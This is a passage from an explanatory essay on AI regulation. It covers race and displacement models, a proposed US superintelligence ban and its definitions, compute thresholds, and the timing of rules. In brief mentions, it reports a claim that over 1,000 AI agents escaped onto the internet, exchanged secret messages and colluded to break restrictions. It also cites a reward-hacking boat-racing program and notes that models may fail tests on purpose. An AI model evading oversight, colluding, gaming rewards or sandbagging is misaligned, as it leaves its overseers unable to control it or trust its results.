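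Enforcement against careless actors raises the break-even point. If the rule also removes an amount K of the original careless activity, it backfires only when m exceeds r / R + K / L. In the example, halving the careless activity removes 10 units for every 40 that careful actors lose, and raises the break-even point from 20 to 45 per cent. A government that cannot stop activity from moving can compensate, up to a point, by catching more careless actors.

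A rule that makes careful work safer without reducing the amount of it cannot backfire in this way, because no activity moves to careless actors. If careful actors cut their risk from 1 to 0.5 and do as much as before, total risk falls from 1.8 to 1.4, even if every careless actor ignores the rule. In practice, safety costs money and will drive away some customers. But if careful actors halve their risk and lose a tenth of their activity to careless ones, total risk is still 1.76, slightly lower than without the rule.

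If careless actors were 100 times as dangerous as careful ones, a rule that only the careful ones followed would backfire if more than 1 per cent of the activity they gave up moved to careless actors. Most of what a careful company gives up would never go to malicious actors, even if they are at least that dangerous, as critics might say. When a bank cancels a chatbot because of new rules, the project will not pass to malicious actors, but its engineers and budget may well go to a careless competitor. Displacement is therefore a more serious risk with careless actors than with malicious ones.

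The model also leaves out the help that careful actors give everyone else by finding flaws and inventing safeguards. Suppose the rule halves careful activity and none of it moves elsewhere, so the total falls to 1.4. If the loss of defensive research then raises the risk of careless work from 5 to more than 7 per unit, the total rises above its original 1.8. A rule can therefore backfire without any leakage, though in this example only if it raises the risk of careless work by more than 40 per cent.

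A critic who says that a rule favours bad actors makes a claim about how much activity will move, how dangerous that activity will become and how much protection will disappear. Nobody has good estimates of these quantities for AI, but people can look for evidence on each.

### Teams racing to be first

The displacement model treats the risk each actor takes as fixed, but in a race it may depend on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winning team took half of the possible precautions, the chance of disaster would be 50 per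 cent.

Every team gives its own success a value of 1 and a disaster a value of 0. The value it gives a rival's success depends on what the paper calls enmity, which is equal for all the teams. At zero enmity, a team does not mind who wins, and at full enmity it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then calculates the level of safety at which no team could do better by changing its own choice.

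The table shows the resulting chance of disaster when abilities range from 0 to 1, calculated with the paper's formulas. With this range, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the largest possible advantage in ability.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
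| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, half enmity | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has to take more risk to win. This complicates the complaint about regulatory capture, because a rule that drives small companies out of the market may be unfair and expensive for customers but may also make the race safer if it leaves two teams instead of five. The paper finds an exception when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams then make it less likely that a weak, desperate team will win.

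Armstrong and colleagues do not include a law that binds only some of the teams, but their model can be used to test one. In a race between two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of anyone's ability, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5. If a law forces one team to take every precaution, the other needs to cut fewer corners to keep up, and its best choice rises to about 0.82. The free team wins two races out of three, but the chance of disaster still falls from 50 per cent to about 12 per cent.

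This result depends on the free team caring about disaster. If that team takes no precautions regardless of what its rival does, a careful team bound by the law can never overtake it, and disaster is certain. The critics are right that the law makes things worse in this case, but the difference is slight. Without the law, even the careful team's best choice would leave about a 93 per cent chance of disaster. Only stopping the other team could reduce that risk much.

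### When sanctions help or hinder

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts for many rounds. A safe team takes precautions that lower its payoff in every round, and it moves at speed 1. An unsafe team skips the precautions and moves faster, at speed s, but has a probability p of a disaster that destroys everything it has gained. A team can also start safely and then copy its rival's last move. In each round, an unsafe team may be caught and earn nothing for that round, which represents a simple form of regulation. Over time, teams imitate whichever strategy has earned more.

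Suppose the final prize is close and far exceeds what a team can earn along the way. An unsafe team finishes s times as fast as a safe one but loses its gains with probability p. Teams do better collectively if all are safe than if all are unsafe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But a single unsafe team among safe ones takes the whole prize, so imitation spreads safe behaviour only if p is above a higher threshold, 1 − 1/(3s).

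If cutting corners makes a team 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 per cent. When the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent, teams are safe even without regulation, so it changes little. Between 33 and 78 per cent, regulation helps, because all the teams would be better off being safe but imitation leads them to cut corners. Below 33 per cent, the teams gain more from speed than they lose through disasters, so a rule that slows them makes them worse off. The range in which regulation helps widens with more teams in the race, because it is more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

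If the prize is very distant, however, teams earn most of their income along the way, and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself. In some cases it spreads too far, and Han and colleagues find that relaxing supervision would make the teams better off.

These results have two limits as evidence against regulation. When a sanction hinders the teams, the harm is that they receive the benefits of AI later; the model doesn't show that malicious actors win. It also measures welfare by the average gains of the teams themselves. A 30 per cent chance of disaster might be acceptable to a start-up whose investors can afford to lose their money, and by this measure the gain in speed would justify it. Accepting that risk for speed would be absurd if the disaster killed people outside the industry. Han and colleagues also consider disasters that hurt rival teams, but those teams are still participants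 in the race.

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe teams that can punish unsafe ones by slowing them down, for example by reporting misconduct or refusing to cooperate. Punishing a rival also slows the team that does it. The paper calls sanctions "a double-edged sword" because they can restrain a dangerous team but can also prevent useful innovation. Safe teams can instead help one another move faster, for instance by sharing staff or knowledge, which can make safety advantageous without the same danger of over-regulation. A government might do something similar by giving careful developers cheaper access to computing power, which would also reduce the activity they lose to careless competitors.

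Another option is to punish only teams that voluntarily commit to safety and then break that commitment. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe behaviour where it harms the teams, without reducing useful risk-taking. A malicious actor has no reason to commit sincerely, so this approach suits careless companies that want customers to trust them.

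### How a rule can backfire when everyone obeys it

A rule can make AI less safe even if nobody breaks it or moves abroad. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it, say for hospitals. Each can pay to make the product safer, and they share the revenue. If the law sets a low safety standard for the specialist alone, the developer can leave the safety work to the specialist, which has to meet the standard anyway.

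A simple numerical example in their model shows the effect. Revenue equals the product's final level of safety and is split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.5. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product to 0.45, the developer adds nothing and the product's safety falls to 0.45. The developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.23. The specialist, which now adds all of the safety, is left with a profit of about 0.02, which is still better than leaving the market.

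A stronger rule that covers both companies can reverse this. If the developer must reach 0.5 before the specialist brings the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without any rule. Neither would have invested so much alone, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue. Under the rule, each can count on the other to contribute.

The developer in this example becomes careless because the law makes somebody else responsible, not because it is malicious or especially reckless. This is a problem for proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, which many critics of frontier rules prefer.

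### Whether rivals would slow down too

The warning about bad actors assumes that a rival will keep going when a careful developer slows down. Grace questions whether people who think AI is very dangerous can assume this, because a rational rival would not want to cause a disaster that killed it too.

Grace compares several simple games. In one, a player loses 1 unit by building AI, and everyone loses 10 in a disaster. If there is no disaster, a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster, each player does best by copying the other. Below 45 per cent, building is the better choice whatever the rival does. Above 90 per cent, neither player should build even if the other does. The exact percentages mean little because Grace made up the payoffs, but the critics' prediction is more plausible when the danger is low or when rivals wrongly believe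 it is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a similar argument that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each side would rather stop racing but has to trust the other to stop too.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model. Two companies choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. Both companies race when the danger is low and wait for safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels either outcome can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A government might do the most good at these levels, since a credible rule could change those expectations. But the model assumes that both companies understand the danger and want to survive, so it gives no reason to expect restraint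 from a malicious actor or one who thinks the danger is imaginary.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder. A company that can improve its AI in secret can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break an informal truce. This is an argument for rules that make companies disclose what their unreleased models can do.

Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that knowing more about abilities usually makes the race more dangerous. In their model, each team makes a single choice, and a leader who learns that a rival is close behind cuts corners to stay ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other repeatedly, so each knows in advance that if it speeds up, its rival can see this and speed up too. Today's AI companies release new models every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. But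 a company that believed its next model would settle the race for good would have much less reason to worry about its rivals' responses, and disclosure could then make it more reckless.

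## Whether a law can describe a technology that does not exist

A rule cannot restrain a careless developer unless a court can tell which systems it covers. Legal definitions can cover too much or too little, and many do both. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs to keep the room quiet excludes quiet dogs but admits noisy parrots. The restaurant's owner can observe dogs before writing the rule, but people drafting a ban on superintelligence have no existing example to study.

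Timing makes the drafting harder. If a law describes only finished superintelligence, nobody can break it until the machine exists, which supporters of a ban consider too late. A law that describes earlier signs of superintelligence may also cover systems that people already use.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

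The definition changed between the announcement and the bill's introduction. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published with the announcement, counted a system as superintelligent if it could "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counted if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first test is harder to meet in the bill as introduced, because a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks. The second test now covers destroying humanity as well as disempowering it.

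The new wording is considerably narrower. A model that writes, translates and plays chess about as well as an ordinary person might have met the first version, but the second requires it to do better than people in more than half of all domains or tasks.

The pause uses a simpler test. It applies to "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Stan reports that the pause would begin immediately and end when the new department had a full staff and clear rules. A later Congress that disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

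Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But nuclear law is much easier to write, because nobody has a measurement for intelligence comparable to the one for uranium enrichment. Regulators class uranium as highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is the isotope uranium-235, and a laboratory can measure that percentage without knowing what the owner plans to do.

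### Banning the warning signs

The sponsors deal with the timing problem by also banning what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

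No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of these traits, and the ban would cover systems that a company used only internally. Because the ban would include possession, everyone who had downloaded an open-weight model might be breaking the law if it turned out to have a listed trait.

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day the sponsors announced the bill. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. The table applies the bill to Astra.

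| What the bill covers | Whether Astra fits |
|---|---|
| Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks | Depends on which tasks and which people the tester chooses |
| Can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Almost certainly not, though no safe test could settle it |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, if it is like the current models the sponsors describe |
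| Can get round restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, on the same basis |
| Can "uplift" the design of weapons of mass destruction | Possibly, for a user who defeats its safeguards |
| Can deceive humans | Yes, if writing a convincing lie on request is enough |
| Can modify its own functions | Yes, if rewriting its own instructions and tools is enough; less clear if the law means its trained parameters |
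| Took at least 10²⁵ operations to train | Almost certainly, since developers first passed that figure in about 2023 |

So Astra might well escape the definition of superintelligence and still be illegal on several counts because of its precursor traits. Much older programs could be illegal too. Pluribus, which beat professional poker players in 2019, bluffs, and bluffing is a way of deceiving humans. If a trait counts simply because it is on the list, a lawyer could not defend Pluribus by arguing that a poker program's bluffs could never lead to superintelligence.

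### "Today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do"

Del Schlangen's main criticism, in Reason in November 2026, was that the bill would outlaw the AI that the leading companies are developing now. He cited the sponsors' own statement, in a press release, that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. It is debatable whether research is speeding up "greatly", even after the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the bill also bans systems that can "automate" research, without specifying how much of it they must automate.

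This is a strong reading, but a court might not adopt it. The phrase could mean a system that runs the whole process of AI research, which is a much harder test to meet than writing some of the code. American courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they can strike down a statute so vague that people cannot tell what it forbids. These doctrines might save a developer at trial, but they would do less to reassure one deciding whether to train a model, because losing could mean prison and the end of the company.

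Reason also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, a reckless person knows of a serious risk and takes it anyway. That standard works well for a driver going twice the speed limit, because drivers know the limit. But a developer usually finds out what a model can do by training it, so a prosecutor could argue that any ambitious training run ignored a known risk of producing a forbidden trait.

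The sponsors do not regard the overlap as a mistake. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that companies are already losing control of their systems. According to the release, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release presents the bill as a way to hold OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to the promises each had made to stop or delay development if safety fell behind.

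If the sponsors are right about the danger, a law that missed these systems would be badly drafted. Their answer responds well to the charge that the bill regulates a fantasy, but it changes what they are asking Congress to approve. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence may not expect to lose a programming assistant they use at work. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs.

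The permanent ban on precursor traits also fits poorly with the temporary pause. Once the pause ended, the department would issue charters for advanced AI, but it could hardly approve a system that the same law forbade anyone to possess. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which may solve the problem for some of them. For example, a developer can leave certain biology papers out of a model's training data. Removing the ability to speed up AI research is much harder, because so much of that research is programming and mathematics. A model that could no longer help with it would probably be a poor programmer.

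Stan describes one of the traits, a system's ability to change its own functions, as a warning sign for the department to watch for. Treating every trait on the list this way would be milder and more workable than a ban. Officials could investigate any system that showed a trait and forbid it only if they found it dangerous.

Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI designs better AI, which then does the same. Reason points out that the phrase appears only once in S. 5493, without a definition. A narrower bill would need one, but the process has no obvious starting point. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on the company's Gemini models, found a change that cut Gemini's training time by about 1 per cent. That is AI improving AI, but few people would think it deserves a prison sentence. The drafters would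 have to choose a point between a 1 per cent saving and a fully automated laboratory, and developers will probably pass through every stage in between.

### Who decides what counts as human performance

Marcus also opposes the bill, though he has called for an AI agency since 2023 and can see arguments for a pause. He called the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking", the testing that compares AI systems with one another and with people. He wrote this on the day of the announcement, before the sponsors had published the full text, but the full text does not remove the problem.

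If a law bans AI that beats people at "most" tasks, whether a model is legal depends on which tasks the tester chooses. Suppose a tester draws up 100 tasks, 40 in programming and mathematics and 60 from the rest of working life. A model beats people at 38 of the first group and 20 of the second, so it wins 58 out of 100 and is illegal. If another tester includes only 20 tasks in programming and mathematics and 80 others, the same model, with the same success rates, wins about 46 and is legal. The result also depends on which people the model is compared with, because a model that writes better contracts than the average adult may still write worse ones than a good lawyer.

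Marcus also feared that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. A government that signed a treaty with this definition could choose a list of tasks on which its own systems scored just below half. Inspectors would then argue over how to count tasks, such as whether cooking a meal is one task or several.

His complaint that the proposal focuses on hypothetical dangers at the expense of present ones is weaker against the bill as introduced, because its list of traits includes hacking and help with weapons, which are already practical concerns. The bill's two critics also differ on this point, since Reason objects that the bill would punish the developers of present systems.

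Marcus instead recommends wording by Aguirre. Under it, developers could keep building narrow tools, and also systems well below the current frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems that combine more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that people could control those systems. Marcus prefers this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only another act of Congress could lift a permanent ban.

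Aguirre's wording compares new systems with existing ones, so nobody has to describe superintelligence in advance, but a relative standard moves with the technology. If the frontier advances every few months, a system that needed permission in January might be well below the frontier by December and no longer need it, even if it was no safer. An authority could prevent this by always comparing new systems with the models of a particular year, but it would then need a way to measure capability across years, which raises the benchmarking problem again.

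The word "superintelligence" has also gained a second meaning. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would use it for AI in general because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", Roll Call reports. NIST, the US standards agency, now uses the same name for its general page on AI research, testing and standards, *Super intelligence* (2017). This second meaning could easily confuse the public debate, since a ban on superintelligence might sound like a ban on all AI. It should not affect a trial, because a court would apply the definition Congress wrote into the act.

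Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that Britain has a bill with the same aim. If both countries passed their bills with different definitions, the same model could be legal in Britain and criminal in the United States. The American sponsors want international agreements, which would require governments to settle on one definition. Each government would know which of its own companies' systems a given wording would cover.

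### Counting operations

A lawmaker can avoid arguments about intelligence by setting a compute threshold, which is based on the number of additions and multiplications used to adjust a model's parameters during training. A machine that performed a billion billion operations a second, roughly the speed of the fastest scientific supercomputers, would take about four months to perform 10²⁵ operations.

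This number was attractive partly because larger training runs had for years produced more capable models with unusual regularity, so computation was a fair guide to capability. A developer can calculate the amount of computation before training begins, while there is still time to take precautions, whereas capability can't be tested until there is a model to test. An inspector can check the developer's figure against the number of chips and how long they ran. And since computation is expensive, a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups.

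| Law or proposal | Operations used in training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | A presumption of "systemic risk", which brings extra safety duties |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10²⁶, and a training cost above $100 million | A safety plan, a means of shutting the model down, and reasonable care to prevent disasters |
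| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, including later modifications | Transparency duties, the heaviest of them only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed in 2026 | 10²⁵ | A pause, then a charter |

Which models a law covers depends heavily on the compute threshold it sets. A standard approximation of a model's training compute is six times the number of parameters it uses at each step times the number of text fragments it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European threshold but below the Californian ones. DeepSeek-V3, the base model behind the Chinese release that surprised American policymakers in January 2025, used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments. This gives 3.3 × 10²⁴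 operations, about a third of the lowest threshold in the table.

DeepSeek could do this because training methods had become more efficient. If efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations in September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, would require only 10²⁵ by spring 2027. A company can also distil a large model into a smaller one, and the smaller model's operation count may leave out most of the computation that made it good. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 tried to close this gap by covering some distilled models directly.

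The measure also weakened because models can do better with more computation at the time of use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better when it has more time. Users can also run many copies of a model on the same problem and keep the best result. Neither method changes the number of operations used in training. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations stays below the European threshold whether it thinks for a second or a week, even if it may be able to find a serious software flaw only when given the week.

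Thresholds can also catch more than lawmakers intended. When European negotiators settled on 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute in late 2023, very few models had passed it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. As chips become cheaper, the threshold becomes less useful for singling out the most advanced models, and it may eventually cover many ordinary products.

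### SB 1047 and models "not yet known to exist"

SB 1047 was an open attempt to regulate AI in advance. A California legislative analysis described its purpose as preventing catastrophic harm from models so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". When legislators passed it in August 2024, no developer was known to have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it selected models by cost and size instead of by the danger of what people did with them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it would apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, even where little was at stake.

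The next five months supported both sides. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed that a model far below the threshold, which the bill would not have covered, could compete with leading American ones, as Newsom had warned. In February xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The bill would have covered Grok 3, and its drafters had correctly predicted that such models would soon arrive.

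But a law's failure to cover a model is a decisive objection only if another available rule would have covered it. Newsom wanted rules based on how and where people use a model, and those have gaps too. They usually list settings such as hospitals and courts, which leaves out a terrorist who asks a general chatbot for help with a virus. The bill would have covered the largest models, and the veto left California with no law of this kind for them for another year.

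### When a measure drifts from its purpose

Winter and Bullock call what happened to the compute threshold "governance misspecification". A law often pursues its purpose by regulating a stand-in that officials can check more easily, as when a speed limit is used to prevent dangerous driving. The law is misspecified when the stand-in does not match the purpose, either because the law was drafted carelessly or because the technology has changed. Winter and Bullock borrowed the idea from AI research, where a system rewarded for a stand-in may pursue it while doing very little of what its developers wanted. In one well-known case, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the race.

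The Audio Home Recording Act, which Winter and Bullock also use against forecasting, shows how this happens in law. To stop people from making endless perfect copies of music, Congress required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocked copies of copies. The act defined a recorder as a device whose primary purpose was recording audio, which left out personal computers because they have many purposes. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, was outside the act too, partly because it took its songs from a computer's hard drive. By then people were copying music mainly with machines that the act did not cover.

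Limits on computing power have become outdated before. American export controls once used processing speed to identify supercomputers of military value. In 1999 Apple advertised its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a supercomputer because the rules restricted its sale in dozens of countries. The government raised the limit repeatedly in those years as ordinary computers became faster. The rule covered too much, which was easy to notice because the companies that lost sales complained. A threshold that covers too little draws no such complaints, since a developer just outside it has no reason to point this out.

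Developers can also make a stand-in drift on purpose. If a training run of 10²⁵ operations triggers a pause and one of 9.9 × 10²⁴ does not, some companies will stop just short. EU rules partly protect against this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not deserve the label. Letting an agency update the number, as Winter and Bullock propose, helps with gradual drift, but the agency still needs to know what the number stands for, so the statute should state its purpose in plain words next to the figure.

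### Capability, computation, company or outcome

Legislators can also define a law's scope by company. The Carnegie Endowment's proposal would regulate the few largest developers as organisations, which avoids classifying each model. Tegmark suggests that legislators could instead name the outcomes to prevent and make developers responsible for them. The table uses four invented systems to compare these two approaches with definitions by capability and by computation.

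| System | By capability | By computation | By company | By outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large firm's most powerful model, used only inside the firm | Covered, if someone tests it | Covered | Covered | Covered once it does harm |
| A start-up's small model for designing viruses | Covered, if the law names that ability | Missed | Missed | Covered once it does harm |
| A very large but harmless model for forecasting the weather | Rightly left out | Covered needlessly | Covered if the firm is large | Rightly left out |
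| A stolen copy of a powerful model, run by criminals | Covered | Covered | Missed | Covered if anyone can find them |

A definition based on capability comes closest to what lawmakers care about, but it relies on tests that a developer may avoid or a model may fail on purpose. One based on computation is the easiest to check, but it misses the start-up, whose model may be the most dangerous of the four. The 2023 executive order partly addressed this gap by setting a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It could do so only because its drafters had already identified biology as a danger.

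A definition by company covers things that a count of operations does not measure, such as how well a firm guards its models and what its staff do with unreleased ones. It suits a period when a handful of firms lead the field, but would fail if a small newcomer overtook them. It also reaches careless companies much more easily than malicious actors, because the latter do not file accounts.

Writing a law around outcomes requires the least knowledge of future technology. SB 1047 described the disasters it was meant to prevent, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage, and that description would apply equally well to a completely new kind of machine. But a law that applies only after the outcome occurs is too late to prevent irreversible harm. If the law instead requires proof beforehand that the outcome will not happen, officials need a way to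 judge that proof, which again means testing capabilities.

Legislators can combine these definitions. They could use computation or company size to decide who must test a model, and the test results to decide what the developer must do next. A crude measure is tolerable for deciding who must test because its mistakes do little harm. The weather model's developer would run some unnecessary tests, show that the model cannot do anything dangerous, and carry on. The more severe the penalty, the more precise the definition has to be. A start-up mistakenly covered by a testing law would lose some staff time, whereas one mistakenly covered by the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could be dissolved, and its founders could go to prison.

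## Whether there will be enough warning to wait

A legislature that has found workable wording still has to decide when to enact it. People who would wait disagree with people who would act now about whether trouble will appear early enough for a law to deal with it. Economists studying the loss of wilderness in the 1970s developed a way to think about such choices.

### The value of an open choice

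A government can postpone flooding a valley for a reservoir, but it cannot restore what was there once the valley is flooded. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that this gives even a government that does not mind taking risks a reason to wait, if it expects to learn more about what the valley is worth. The economist Claude Henry made the same argument that year. Economists call the benefit of waiting option value, or more strictly quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

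In an invented example, a region is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. It would gain 100 if the valley is ordinary and lose 80 if the valley is precious, and the two are equally likely. Flooding the valley now is worth 10 on average. If a survey will settle the question within a year, the region can wait and flood only if the valley is ordinary, which is worth 50 on average. Even if the delay reduces that by 5, waiting is worth 45.

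Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can use this argument to say that people should learn more before building a machine, because building it may be irreversible. But opponents can use the same argument against the ban because, as the OECD points out, the costs of a policy can be irreversible too. A company cannot recover what it spent complying with a rule that proves pointless, and repealing a ban does not help a patient who died while it held up a cure. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, discusses how option value relates to the theory of business investment, in which a firm may do well to delay building a factory it could never resell. A legislature could delay a burdensome rule for the same reason, especially as temporary bans tend to last.

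Which of the two claims is stronger depends on the case. At the extreme, the asymmetry Aguirre describes favours caution about the technology, because a legislature can repeal a ban but nobody can undo extinction. In less extreme cases, the rule may be harder to reverse than the technology, as when a treaty restricts a hosted model that its developer could switch off.

The argument also depends on where the new information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is reasonable for a valley, but Ball thinks that nobody can test superintelligence without building large parts of it. If people can learn only by building, a complete halt would keep the choice open, but they would learn nothing that helps them make it. A cap such as Aguirre's, which allows smaller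 systems, would let some learning continue.

### A calculation with invented numbers

An invented example shows what the choice of timing depends on. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a future technology is dangerous. If it is, it will do harm of 1,000 unless a rule prevents it. A rule costs 20. If lawmakers write it early, before they know much, it has a 30 per cent chance of preventing the harm. If they write it after a warning, it has an 80 per cent chance.

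Acting early brings a certain loss of 20. The rule misses 70 per cent of the time, which leaves an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 70, so the total expected loss is 90.

Waiting causes no loss if the technology is harmless. If it is dangerous and a warning comes in time, lawmakers adopt a rule that causes a loss of 20 and fails to prevent the harm 20 per cent of the time, so the average loss is 220. If no warning comes in time, the loss is 1,000. Given a 10 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous and a 90 per cent chance of a timely warning, the expected loss from waiting is 0.1 × (0.9 × 220 + 0.1 × 1,000) = 29.8. If the chance of a timely warning is only 20 per cent, the expected loss is 84.4.

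| Policy | Chance that the early rule hits | Chance of a timely warning | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | – | – | 100 |
| Act early | 30% | – | 90 |
| Wait | – | 90% | 29.8 |
| Wait | – | 20% | 84.4 |
| Spend 5 on preparation, then wait | – | 60% | 58.2 |
| Act early with a better-aimed rule | 80% | – | 40 |

Someone who shares Hanson's view that progress comes in small steps might choose the 90 per cent figure, and would be right to wait. Someone who expects little notice faces a much closer decision. In that case, spending 5 on preparation, in the form of staff and testing, that raises the chance of a timely warning from 20 to 60 per cent reduces the expected loss from 84.4 to 58.2, including the 5 spent. Each extra percentage point reduces the loss by 0.78 before that cost, so the spending is worthwhile if it adds more than about 6.4 points.

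An early rule that hits its target 80 per cent of the time has an expected loss of only 40. That beats both preparation and waiting with little chance of a warning, though it still loses to waiting if a warning is 90 per cent likely. In general, if *a* is the chance that the early rule hits and *w* is the chance of a timely warning, acting early is better than waiting when

a > 0.2 + 0.78w

The early rule has to hit its target at least 36 per cent of the time if the chance of a warning is 20 per cent, and at least 90 per cent of the time if the chance is 90 per cent, which is more often than the later rule does.

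If a timely warning is 90 per cent likely, waiting is better than a badly aimed early rule even when the technology is certain to be dangerous, with a loss of 298 for waiting and 720 for the rule. If a warning is only 20 per cent likely, the early rule is better once the chance of danger exceeds about 14 per cent. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about when to regulate, because they may differ on how well aimed early rules are or how likely a timely warning is.

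Lawmakers can also pass the 30 per cent rule now and replace it if a warning comes. With a 20 per cent chance of warning, the expected loss is then about 79, slightly lower than for either acting once or waiting. This assumes that passing the first rule leaves them able to legislate again, and that a rule that misses does no damage. If such a rule raised the harm by a third, as in the earlier example of activity moving to careless actors, acting early just once would have an expected loss of about 113, which is worse than never regulating.

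### Why a faster technology may call for slower adoption

Daron Acemoglu, whom Cochrane criticises, has studied timing with a much fuller model. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, an event the paper calls a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power, because people misuse the same abilities that make it productive.

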